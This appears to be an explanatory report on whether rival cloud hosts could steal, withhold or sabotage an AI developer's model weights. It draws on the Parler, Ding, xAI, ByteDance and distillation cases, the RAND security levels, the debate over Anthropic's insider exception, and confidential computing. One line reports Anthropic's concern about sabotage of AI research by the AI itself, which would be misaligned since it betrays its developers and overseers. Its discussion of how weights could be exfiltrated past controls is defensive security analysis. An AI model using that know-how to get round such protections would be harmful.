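Amazon's suspension of Parler in January 2021 is closer to an AI tenant's situation, because Amazon took away the servers Parler ran on. Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump, used Amazon's cloud. Amazon suspended it on 10 January, four days after a crowd of Trump's supporters stormed the US Capitol. Amazon said Parler had failed to remove posts that encouraged violence. Parler had little more than a day's warning, and its site went offline. Eleven days later it had only a minimal web presence that relied on a Russian-owned service, according to *Parler loses early legal battle* (Rosenblatt, 2021).

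Parler asked a federal court in Seattle to make Amazon restore the service. It argued that Amazon had broken their contract by not allowing 30 days to fix the problem, and had conspired with Twitter to remove a competitor. Judge Barbara Rothstein refused on 21 January. She found that Amazon's terms let it suspend a customer at once for breaking its rules, and that Parler had not denied breaking them (US District Court for the Western District of Washington, *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction*). She called the evidence of a conspiracy "dwindlingly slight" (SiliconANGLE, *Parler stays offline after judge blocks attempt to reinstate it on Amazon*, 2021) and rejected any suggestion that the public interest favoured making Amazon host "abusive, violent content" (Legal IT Insider, *Judge denies Parler’s request for reinstatement by Amazon Web Services*).

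The ruling covered only Parler's emergency request. Parler came back online in mid-February with a smaller host, and in March it dropped the federal case and sued Amazon in state court.

Anthropic would be a more sympathetic plaintiff than Parler, because the judge's view of the public interest in Parler's case depended on the violent posts. But if SpaceX gave the 90 days' notice that its contracts require, it would not be breaching them. Anthropic would have a stronger case if SpaceX took the machines back without notice. Even then, Parler waited eleven days for the judge to rule against it, and an AI service could lose many customers in that time.

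A customer that loses a model is in a much better position than a tenant that loses machines. Windsurf kept its own software and could still offer its users other companies' models, even if they liked those less. No other model is quite like Claude, but a customer can start using a substitute the same day. A tenant that loses its machines has to find others, move its weights and data there, and get its service working again. H100s are interchangeable, but a tenant can't quickly find hundreds of thousands of spare ones. Amazon's decision shut down Parler, but losing SpaceX would only shrink Anthropic's service, because Anthropic has three other large hosts.

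The Windsurf case is still good evidence of motive. An AI developer withdrew something a customer depended on, at short notice, because it expected the customer to become part of a rival. Kaplan also cited scarce capacity, which is the reason Musk has given for possibly taking machines back from Anthropic. A rival host could easily have both reasons.

### Theft by employees

The best-documented theft of AI secrets was at Google, where Linwei Ding, a software engineer hired in 2019, took confidential documents about the company's AI chips and the supercomputers built from them. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* puts the total at thousands of pages. In 2023 Ding founded Zhisuan, a Chinese company that proposed to train large AI models. Prosecutors said documents showed plans to replicate and upgrade Google's computing platform for China's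 needs, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026).

According to the indictment, Ding began copying files in May 2022 and continued for about a year without Google noticing. Google questioned him in December 2023 about some more recent uploads, and he assured it that he had deleted them. Later that month, Google learned that he had presented himself at a conference in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It then searched its older network records and found the earlier copying.

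A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The theft convictions stand. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, as Miller (2026) reports in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. The prison term was light, since each theft count carried a maximum of ten years. The judge also fined Ding $2,500 according to Miller, or $25,000 according to Business Today.

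Ding took documents, and the theft of a model's weights would be easier to spot because the download would be much larger. But Google missed his copying for more than a year, even though it owned the network and employed the investigators. A tenant would be less able to notice a host's employee doing the same on the host's network.

xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, has accused its own former staff of theft. It sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, in August 2025. In xAI's *Complaint* (2025), the company accused him of breaching his confidentiality agreement, misappropriating trade secrets and fraud. Li had sold about $7 million of company shares and resigned three days later, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025). xAI says that when it confronted him he admitted in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, that he had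 taken secrets and tried to cover his tracks. The suit and an FBI investigation were still under way in June 2026, according to heise online's *AI secrets*.

xAI was less successful against OpenAI, which it sued in September 2025 for allegedly poaching employees to get at its secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026. She wrote that xAI might have claims against "a couple of its former employees" but had alleged nothing to show that OpenAI induced them to steal, or that they used stolen secrets once they worked there, according to MLex's *OpenAI wins dismissal of xAI trade secret US lawsuit* (2026).

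xAI tried again with an amended complaint, and on 15 June the judge dismissed that too, this time without letting xAI revise it. xAI had not shown that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have disclosed anything confidential, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). The judge also held that asking a new employee about past work does not amount to encouraging theft, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) explains. She never had to decide whether OpenAI had received any secrets.

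If a SpaceX technician copied Claude's weights, Anthropic would likewise find it easier to sue the technician than the company. But its case against SpaceX would be stronger than xAI's against OpenAI, because the technician would be working for SpaceX, which had agreed by contract that the model belonged to Anthropic. Li was working for xAI, not OpenAI, when he allegedly took the files.

Anthropic would also struggle to prove that SpaceX had used the weights or the methods behind them. The law firm Beck Reed Riden discusses this difficulty in *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*. A trained model contains no readable record of where its abilities came from, so a developer that suspects a rival usually has to rely on circumstantial evidence, such as the rival's suspiciously fast progress.

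Such arguments can succeed. The law firm cites WeRide, a self-driving car company that accused its former chief executive and its head of hardware of copying its source code for a new competitor, AllRide. A California court barred them from using the code in 2019, and in 2020 it ruled against AllRide because the company had destroyed evidence. A host that deletes its logs could lose in the same way, but only if the tenant already suspects enough to sue.

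### Training on a rival's answers

Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, lets a developer acquire some of a rival model's abilities without copying its weights. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* points out that the developer needs only ordinary customer access. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but disputes arise when a company distils someone else's model without permission.

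American accusations against Chinese developers increased in 2026. In February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026). In June it accused Alibaba of the "largest known distillation attack" on its models, lasting from 22 April to 5 June, according to Uren's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026).

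In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build its new K3, according to Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*. In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint warning that named six Chinese companies, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). At the end of that month, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distillation, according to Ruberry (2026), *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

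China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the charge and argued that distillation is common in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, translated by Georgetown University's CSET. Some independent researchers also objected that the claim about Moonshot lacked evidence, and they pointed to K3's technical innovations, as Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*.

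The case against MiniMax rests on the accuser's own account, but it is more detailed than the case against Moonshot, for which Kratsios cited only unspecified "information." In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic said it identified MiniMax from data attached to the requests and from the infrastructure behind them, then checked the timing against MiniMax's published product plans. It also said that when it released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

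Musk's testimony is stronger evidence than any of these accusations because he was under oath and describing his own company's conduct. On 30 April 2026, during his lawsuit against OpenAI, OpenAI's lawyer asked him whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's models. Musk replied that AI companies generally do this. When the lawyer asked if that meant yes, he answered "Partly", according to WIRED's *Elon Musk Seemingly Admits xAI Has Used OpenAI’s Models*.

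Musk runs the company that now hosts Claude in Memphis, so his answer is the most direct public evidence that a rival host would want its tenant's outputs. It is weaker evidence that SpaceX would take them from a tenant, because a host that secretly read its tenant's traffic would risk prosecution and the loss of its largest source of rent, while a developer that distils a competitor's model as a customer mainly risks losing its account or being sued.

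### Tampering with a training run

The closest public case of tampering took place inside ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. A doctoral intern interfered with a team's model training in June and July 2024, apparently because they were unhappy with how the company allocated computing resources. ByteDance dismissed the intern in August and informed their university. It made no public statement until October, when a report of the incident spread on the messaging service WeChat.

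ByteDance confirmed that an intern had maliciously interfered with a research project in its commercial technology team, but said the damage did not reach its commercial projects, online services or large language models. People online claimed that the interference had affected more than 8,000 GPUs. TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024) quotes a claim of millions of dollars in losses, while the South China Morning Post found posts that put them in the tens of millions. ByteDance called such claims exaggerated.

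In November ByteDance sued the former intern in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). eWeek took the lawsuit as a sign that the damage was greater than ByteDance first admitted. News outlets do not appear to have reported a ruling.

The scale of the damage can't be determined from the sum ByteDance demanded. At $3 per GPU per hour, a plausible rental price in 2024, a cluster of 8,000 GPUs would cost about $576,000 a day. ByteDance's claim would cover about two days of wasted work, and a loss of $10 million would take 17 days. The interference went on over two months, so losses of that size were possible if the cluster was that large. ByteDance had reason to play down the incident in October, but in court it had reason to claim as much as it could, and its claim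 was still far below the online figures.

The case shows that one intern with ordinary access can disrupt training for weeks. A host's administrators can have deeper access than that. But this intern reportedly acted out of frustration, whereas a host that wanted to slow a rival would have reason to be more careful and to make the sabotage look like faulty hardware.

### How victims find out

Windsurf and Parler knew immediately what they had lost. When the act was hidden, the victims relied on evidence from their own systems. Google went back through its network records, Anthropic examined the requests that MiniMax had sent to Claude, and ByteDance could investigate its own staff and machines. A tenant at a rival's site would have to ask the host for much of this evidence. A host that copied Claude's weights from memory would not need to send Claude any requests, so it would leave no record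 like the one that exposed MiniMax.

A host sometimes detects suspected theft from its tenant. In 2024, according to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers saw people they suspected of links to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's programming interface. Microsoft was OpenAI's main host and a major investor. A host with good security staff can therefore protect its tenant from outsiders, but the tenant can't expect those staff to report an operation their own managers ordered.

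Chance also played a large part. Google looked further into Ding's activity only after he had appeared in public as the head of another company. Someone who copied the same files and stayed out of sight might never have been prosecuted. The known cases are those in which secrecy failed, so they can't be used to estimate how often it succeeds.

These cases are also a poor guide to how a corporate host would behave. Ding and the ByteDance intern acted as individuals, and the companies accused of distillation were customers with no control over the machines. Amazon controlled the machines, but it acted openly and did not run a social network of its own. A company that secretly acted against its tenant would have far better access than any of them, and more to lose.

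## Threat assessments: whether security promises cover the host itself

Security specialists usually describe a developer's model security by the attackers it could stop. The best-known scale for AI comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. They catalogued 38 kinds of attack that could give someone a copy of a model's weights, and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each tied to a class of attacker. A developer at a given level should be able to stop that class and all weaker ones.

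| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A few days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups on routine operations | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
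| SL5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

SL3 is the first level on the scale to cover insiders. Nevo and colleagues advise developers to reduce the number of people who can reach the weights, run a programme to detect disloyal staff, and keep copies on a few closely watched systems. They also list physical break-ins and attacks through suppliers, and a cloud provider mostly counts as a supplier. A commenter on Habryka (2025), *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, searched the RAND report for the word "insider" and found that it nearly always referred to employees. The description of SL3, however, gives employees only as an example, so the term could also cover other people with access.

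The scale works best when the organisation running the machines wants to protect the weights and the attacker is someone else. It fits a rival host badly because the host already has physical access, administrator accounts and control of the cameras, all of which an outside group might spend a year and $10 million trying to obtain. A data centre could therefore deserve a high rating against foreign hackers and still give its tenant no protection from the company that owns it. Renting from four hosts at once also goes against the advice to keep copies of the weights in few places.

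Other organisations have since built on RAND's work. Google DeepMind uses the levels in its Frontier Safety Framework to recommend stronger security as a model's dangerous abilities increase. Developers who sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, completed in July 2025, agree to state which attackers they defend against, and these must include insiders. In 2025 a group of specialists called the SL5 Task Force began working out what a developer would have to build to reach the top level.

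SL5 remains a long way off. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, reports that Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy, believes SL5 is not currently possible. Anthropic (2026) announced in April that "moonshot" research projects into security against the best-resourced attackers were under way, but these projects do not protect the models already running in other companies' buildings.

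### Anthropic's promise and its exceptions

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. From 2023 until early 2026, the policy tied a model's abilities to sets of protections called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are separate from RAND's similarly numbered levels. The ASL-3 security standard required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

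According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the standard covered hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, "corporate espionage teams", Anthropic's own employees, and states using untargeted methods. It covered neither states that specifically targeted Anthropic nor about ten other organisations with state-level resources that could develop entirely new attacks.

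On 14 May 2025 Anthropic widened the exception for insiders in its security policy. The policy had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded every insider working for a state and every "sophisticated" insider, defined as someone who has access to "systems that process model weights" or can request temporary access to them. Anthropic called this a minor revision to a footnote. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under ASL-3.

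Anthropic gave its reasons in a change log reprinted in the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Its main concern was that many people might use an unguarded model to make chemical or biological weapons. It thought this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the model's safeguards than through theft, and that the few employees able to steal the model added little to the risk. For the danger of AI automating AI research, it was more worried about sabotage by the AI itself.

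Greenblatt (2024), an AI safety researcher, criticised the change on 23 May 2025 in his running series of posts, *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*. He thought the definition might cover a large share of Anthropic's technical staff, since many of them probably work with the weights directly. He also pointed out that criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that can't resist its own insiders may not be able to resist organised crime. This argument applies to hosts too, because a hacker who takes over a host administrator's account gains that person's access even if the host is honest.

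The timing made Greenblatt suspect that Anthropic had been failing its old standard, though he acknowledged that it might have complied throughout. Another researcher, Owen Cotton-Barratt, replied that a company may learn more about a risk as the deadline approaches and reasonably decide that a lower standard is enough. Greenblatt answered that outsiders need time to object before a change takes effect. Neither of them mentioned hosts, but the exception became Anthropic's main defence when the question of hosts came up six months later.

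### Habryka's charge

Oliver Habryka runs the organisation behind LessWrong, an online forum used by many AI safety researchers. In November 2025, on the day Anthropic announced that Microsoft would host Claude, he argued there that a developer's model weights are at most as secure as its host. He reasoned that Anthropic's promise to resist corporate espionage teams covered any such teams at Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and that Anthropic probably could not resist those.

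The three companies sell Claude in many regions, which suggested to Habryka that its weights are in many of their ordinary data centres. If a senior executive at one of the companies ordered a theft, he argued, the company's team would have nearly unlimited physical access to the machines and could alter records that might expose the theft. A competent team could then extract the weights without too much difficulty. Habryka doubted that Anthropic had its own cameras in these buildings or entry records that the host could not falsify.

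The first step is well supported, because a cloud company can't serve Claude from its own machines without having the weights there. The other steps are inferences. Habryka's evidence that the machines were vulnerable was mostly indirect. Anthropic had published a paper on protecting models from the machines' operators, and most of the measures in it were not standard practice. He inferred that Anthropic's own hosts had not fully adopted them either. That is plausible, but Anthropic may have recommended the measures because its hosts had already adopted them privately.

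Habryka added, with little confidence, that Microsoft's data centres might be easier to steal from than Amazon's or Google's, even for outsiders. There is some independent reason to worry about Microsoft, because a US government review board called its security culture inadequate in 2024, after Chinese hackers had read American officials' email. But the hackers got in through Microsoft's online systems, so the case is weak evidence about the physical security of its data centres.

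Habryka's complaint was that Anthropic seemed not to be keeping a specific promise. He did not accuse the company of recklessness, and he wasn't sure that better security at Anthropic would be good for the world, since developers might race less if they knew rivals could steal the results.

### Anthropic's replies

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, answered first. He wrote that Anthropic applies its ASL-3 protections wherever it deploys its models, and that "cloud environments are no different". Anthropic had made no exceptions for the hosts Habryka named. Clinton said he could not discuss particular partnerships.

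This is consistent with Anthropic's ASL-3 report, published in May. Anthropic listed attacks on cloud providers among the threats it had considered, and required partners to have security controls equivalent to its own. The controls included audit logs, separation between customers, approval before anyone could access a deployed model, and protection against the partner's own insiders.

Such controls can stop a disloyal technician at Amazon, but they are much weaker against an order from Amazon's leadership, because the people who enforce them work for Amazon. Habryka asked whether Clinton was confident that none of the hosts could extract the weights even with an executive's backing, and said that if so, Anthropic was keeping its promise. According to Habryka, Clinton replied briefly that the May 2025 change, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern.

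Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, argued directly that theft ordered by a host's executives was outside the policy's scope, and that this was separate from Clinton's point about the security of cloud partners. The two replies are compatible, because Anthropic could require good security from its hosts without promising anything about what a host's own leaders might do.

Karnofsky also found the threat implausible. He doubted that these companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that executives would agree to such a plan, "at least until/unless AI capabilities are far beyond today's". At the time, he worried mainly about individuals and small terrorist groups getting hold of a model, and he thought security that stopped most opportunistic thieves was enough to prevent that. He accepted that theft by a host could matter more as models improved.

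Other participants questioned Habryka's technical assumptions. One argued that access to a machine does not necessarily give access to its data, citing Amazon's Nitro System, which is designed to keep even Amazon's most privileged staff out of customers' data. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps in it. Habryka replied that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of breaking in. Amazon also designs Nitro and issues its updates, so the system protects customers better against individual Amazon employees than against the company itself.

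Another critic pointed out that customers routinely rely on hosts they can't fully check, and use other controls to reduce the risk. Habryka had not examined those controls, so the critic thought he had no basis for calling them inadequate. This is a fair objection to Habryka's confidence, but Anthropic keeps the details of its arrangements secret, so no outsider could have done the analysis the critic wanted.

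### Who counts as an insider

Much of the disagreement between Habryka and Karnofsky was over the word "insiders". Habryka took it to mean people who work for Anthropic, perhaps including contractors. On that reading, a Google executive is an outsider, and a team acting on the executive's orders is a corporate espionage team of the kind Anthropic had promised to resist. Karnofsky thought the word naturally included anyone with authorised access, whoever employed them. He cited the US cybersecurity agency CISA, whose definition of an insider includes vendors and repair staff with regular access.

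Karnofsky then narrowed his reading of the policy. It defined sophisticated insiders by their access to systems that process the weights, but he had taken this to mean people authorised to access the weights themselves. Even after asking colleagues, he wasn't sure why the definition was worded that way. He thought Anthropic's promise covered host employees who could reach the machines but weren't authorised to access the weights. He had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against them, but added that this was not his decision and that he didn't know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners.

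| Who might steal the weights | On Habryka's reading | On Karnofsky's later reading |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic employee authorised to access the weights | Excluded | Excluded |
| Host employee authorised to access the weights | Covered | Excluded |
| Host employee who can reach the machines but is not authorised | Covered | Covered |

The third row weakens Anthropic's original defence. Most executives and data-centre managers at Google presumably have no authorisation to access Claude's weights. If so, the promise covers them again under Karnofsky's narrower reading, and Anthropic has to be able to stop them. Habryka made this point, and by the end of their exchange he and Karnofsky disagreed mainly about whether unauthorised people at a host could get the weights. Karnofsky guessed that they would find it quite difficult, but was not confident.

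Habryka and Karnofsky also disagreed about how many people the exception covered. Habryka estimated that a definition based on access to the machines would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, while readers of the policy had assumed 50 to 100. Karnofsky did not believe that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorised access to the weights, and thought Anthropic's own staff made up most of the excluded group.

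The policy's wording supports Habryka. Anthropic attached the footnote about sophisticated insiders to the words "internal employees", and justified the exception in its change log by referring to the small number of "employees" who might be capable of theft. Whoever wrote those passages was probably not thinking about Google's executives. Ordinary security usage supports Karnofsky, but a company that promises to resist corporate espionage should say so if it means to exclude the three corporations with the easiest access.

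### Whether a theft would pay

Habryka thought theft by one of the three hosts was unlikely but possible. He estimated about a 50% chance that at least one had a corporate espionage team capable of it, and about a 6% chance that any would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year. He presented both figures as personal guesses and did not derive them from past cases. If the three companies were equally likely to try and decided independently, 6% would mean about 2% for each.

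He explained his reasoning in an exchange on X with Max Hodak, a neurotechnology entrepreneur. His example assumes that 30% of Microsoft's value depends on having the best AI model, and that stealing Claude's weights would raise the chance of that by ten percentage points. The expected gain would then be 3% of the company's value, or $90 billion if the company is worth $3 trillion.

The theft pays if discovery would cost the company less than the expected gain divided by the chance of discovery. At a 10% chance of discovery, the break-even loss is 30% of the company's value, and at a 50% chance it is 6%. Below a 3% chance, the theft pays even if discovery would destroy the company.

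Hodak objected that Microsoft would lose far more than it could gain. The theft would almost certainly be a felony, executives would go to prison, prosecutors would probably charge the company too, and the damage to Microsoft would be permanent. A cloud company also depends on the trust of thousands of other customers, many of whom would ask whether it had read their files too. He put the chance that Microsoft had a team attacking its own American customers at about zero, and did not think executives would treat such a crime as a business calculation.

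Habryka agreed that the bet looked poor at the time, but thought it could become attractive within months. He replied that executives under enough pressure do sometimes commit felonies, and compared the scale of the scandal to Volkswagen's. Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to cheat emissions tests, and its shares lost about a third of their value in two days in September 2015 after American regulators exposed the cheating. An American court later sentenced one of its managers to seven years in prison. A loss of a third is slightly more than the break-even figure in Habryka's example, so with these numbers a theft would be a bad bet, but only by a small margin.

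The assumed gain is probably too high. A company that stole Claude could not openly sell it, so it would have to use the weights secretly to improve its own model, which takes time and involves more people. The stolen version would also soon be out of date. A host that stole four new versions in a year, with a 10% chance of being caught each time, would have a 34% chance of being caught at least once. If the year's thefts together brought the same 3% gain, they would be worthwhile only if getting caught cost less than about 9% of the host's value.

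Discovery would cost Google and Amazon even more because they own stakes in Anthropic, and SpaceX even more because it depends on rent. The calculation also leaves out the personal incentives of the people who make the decision. An executive who might go to prison has more to fear than the shareholders, but one who expects to lose their job if the company falls behind may take risks the shareholders would reject.

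The chance of discovery affects the result most, and it is the number outsiders know least about. Hodak's argument is persuasive only if a theft would probably be discovered.

### Anthropic's policy in 2026

Habryka suggested three remedies, in order of preference. Anthropic could add an explicit exception for major computing providers, choose another word for the people it wanted to exclude, or at least define "insider". Karnofsky said he would push for a clarification or revision in the next version.

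Anthropic published that version, 3.0, on 24 February 2026. It was a complete rewrite that removed the detailed lists of attackers Habryka and Karnofsky had argued about. Anthropic still commits to keeping its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do. It now recommends stronger security, at about RAND's SL4, for the whole industry, but does not promise to adopt it alone. Williams and Freund thought this weakened Anthropic's future commitments, though not its existing protections. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky noted that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, even if readers got the impression that it was binding.

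Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, two months after the SpaceX deal. In it Anthropic does not mention SpaceX or any other host, or say whether a host's staff count as insiders. In the most relevant passage, Anthropic recommends that developers whose models can automate AI research make sure that even insiders with the highest access can't use a model to cause a catastrophe. The passage refers to "employees and contractors", up to the chief executive. This sounds like the developer's own organisation, as Habryka had argued, although a hosting company could arguably be a contractor.

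Anthropic also recommends that developers of such powerful models defend against the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime. Developers who are bound by one need not "be treated as threats to each other's model weights". No such regime exists yet. If Anthropic applied this reasoning to its present hosts, it would have to consider whether each one might plausibly steal its model weights, and could not exempt a rival on the grounds that both had accepted the same rules.

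Anthropic also requires its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee responsible for carrying out the policy, to check that major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, are consistent with it. The SpaceX agreements seem large enough to need this review. Anthropic has not published the result of any such review and reserves the right to remove details about the organisations it works with from its public risk reports.

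The second of those risk reports, published on 14 August 2026, is more informative about hosts. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog post, describes it. Anthropic still counts corporate espionage among the threats its ASL-3 protections should stop, and still excludes sophisticated insiders, so the question Habryka raised remains open. Anthropic also warned that its exposure to theft was growing as new computing capacity came online at providers with uneven security. It did not name those providers, but SpaceX was the largest new host in the period the report covered.

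Anthropic listed ten controls that protect its weights, including two-person approval for access, physical security keys, hourly logins for privileged cloud accounts, and limits on how much data can leave. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company added caveats to six of the ten and removed those caveats from the public version. Several of the controls restrict Anthropic's own staff, devices and accounts, and would not directly stop a host's administrator working on the layers beneath Anthropic's systems.

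The limit on outgoing data is one control that can depend on the host. Anthropic explained in its ASL-3 report that because model weights are so large, slowing outgoing traffic could make them very difficult to steal before someone noticed. At a hypothetical limit of one megabyte per second, copying a two-terabyte model would take 23 days. But a host that runs the site's network could lift the limit, and its technicians could carry storage equipment out of the building.

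The weights are also more dangerous than they were when Karnofsky called the threat implausible. Anthropic held its Mythos 5 model back from general release in 2026 because of its skill at hacking. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* explains that the company then released Fable 5, which has the same weights with more safeguards around them. Any data centre that serves Fable 5 therefore holds the weights of Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to invited organisations. Someone who stole those weights could run the model without the added safeguards.

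Anthropic expects rivals to be more tempted to steal its models' weights as it makes it harder for them to distil the models or buy access under false names. A rival that hosts the models has the same temptation as any other competitor, and much better access to the weights.

### What other developers publish

OpenAI has discussed the problem of hosts more directly than most developers. *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) called for AI chips that let weights stay encrypted until they reach the chip, stronger separation between customers who share a data centre, and better physical security. These were proposals for the industry, and OpenAI did not say how much of this Microsoft already provided. The 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's counterpart to Anthropic's policy, sets security requirements for its more dangerous models but does not promise that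 a host's leadership would be unable to copy them.

Google DeepMind faced the problem less often because Google mostly runs its models in its own data centres. Its Frontier Safety Framework bases the recommended level of security on what a model can do, regardless of who owns the machines. That mattered little until Google agreed to rent chips from SpaceX. If Google puts Gemini's weights on those chips, it will face the same question as Anthropic about whether its security promises cover the host.

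SpaceX's published commitments concern its own model. In the August 2025 version of its risk management framework, xAI stated that its security was sufficient to stop a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing Grok. Tenants in Memphis may benefit from the same fences, guards and network defences, which protect them against outsiders. But a promise to protect Grok from theft does not restrict SpaceX's own access to Claude.

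Amazon, Google and Microsoft make broader promises to their customers than SpaceX does, and have well-developed systems for limiting what their own staff can do. SpaceX is new to the business and has published much less. Having less evidence is a better reason to be cautious about SpaceX than any guess about its intentions.

### How much weight to give the experts

Specialists are most useful on questions they can test, such as whether a technician with access to a running machine can read its memory. Neither Habryka nor Karnofsky was certain of the answer. An expert who had inspected Anthropic's arrangements at each host could say much more, but anyone with that access has probably promised to keep the details secret. Anthropic could settle the argument about wording by stating whether its security standard covers theft ordered by a host's leadership.

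Experts have much less evidence for estimating whether a company would attempt theft, because they know of no past thefts by hosts from which to calculate a rate. The year covered by Habryka's estimate ended in November 2026 with no public report of an attempt. His 6% estimate implied a 94% chance of no attempt, while Hodak's view implied a chance of nearly 100%. Even if any attempt would certainly have become public, the lack of reports supports Hodak's view over Habryka's by a ratio of only about 1.06 to 1. Both men were also assessing Google, Amazon and Microsoft, not SpaceX.

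A tenant needs only a rough probability of theft to decide how much protection is worth buying. Suppose, for illustration, that SpaceX had a 2% chance of stealing Claude's weights in a year, and that a theft would cost Anthropic a tenth of its $1.1 trillion value at flotation. The expected loss would be $2.2 billion a year, or about 6% of the $37 billion a year that Anthropic is due to pay SpaceX. Protection that reliably prevented theft would be worth buying if it added no more than about 6% to that bill. If the chance were 0.2%, the limit would be about 0.6%.

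## How confidential computing and attestation work, and what they cost

Confidential computing is the main technical protection a tenant can buy against its host. The tenant runs its work inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), which is meant to shut out the machine's operator. Chip makers developed the technology largely so that customers such as banks and hospitals could put sensitive data in the cloud. An AI developer can use it to protect model weights from a rival's administrators.

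### Why ordinary encryption leaves a gap

A tenant can encrypt its weights before copying them to the host's storage, and again whenever they cross a network. A host that copies the disk or records the traffic gets only encrypted data. But a chip normally can't compute with encrypted weights, so the tenant's program has to fetch the key, decrypt the weights and keep them in memory for as long as the service runs, which may be weeks.

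Cloud companies usually run a customer's programs in a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer inside a real one. The company manages it with software called a hypervisor, which can ordinarily read everything in the virtual machine's memory, including encryption keys. Disk encryption therefore helps if someone steals a drive, but does little against the company that runs the hypervisor.

In principle, a chip could compute directly on encrypted numbers, a technique called homomorphic encryption. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues say in *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) that this can multiply computing time and data size by up to 10,000. They conclude that TEEs are currently the only practical way to protect a large language model while it runs.

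### A protected machine inside the host's machine

The processor encrypts a confidential virtual machine's memory with a key that never leaves the chip. Intel and AMD sell data-centre processors that do this. The hypervisor can still start, pause and stop the virtual machine, but it can't read its memory.

Most AI computation happens on GPUs, so the protection has to cover them too. Nvidia introduced a confidential mode with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. In this mode, the GPU blocks outside access to a protected region of its memory, and its own components can't write readable data outside that region. The mode also closes the usual maintenance routes. Servers normally contain a small management computer that technicians can log in to remotely, but in confidential mode this computer can get little information beyond whether the GPU is healthy, according to Nvidia's white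 paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025).

The weights reach the GPU over PCIe, the standard connection between components in a server. The GPU can't read the virtual machine's encrypted memory directly, so the virtual machine encrypts the data with a key it shares only with the GPU and places it in a staging area outside that memory, called a bounce buffer. The GPU copies the data from there and decrypts it. Each message carries a code that exposes any change, and the virtual machine and the GPU both count the messages, so decryption fails if the host alters a message or resends an old one.

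A newer method, TDISP, lets the GPU exchange data directly with the virtual machine while hardware at each end encrypts the link. This avoids the bounce buffer, but the processor, the GPU and the software must all support TDISP.

### Releasing the key

Before sending a key, the tenant needs to know that it is dealing with a genuine protected machine. The machine proves this remotely through a process called attestation.

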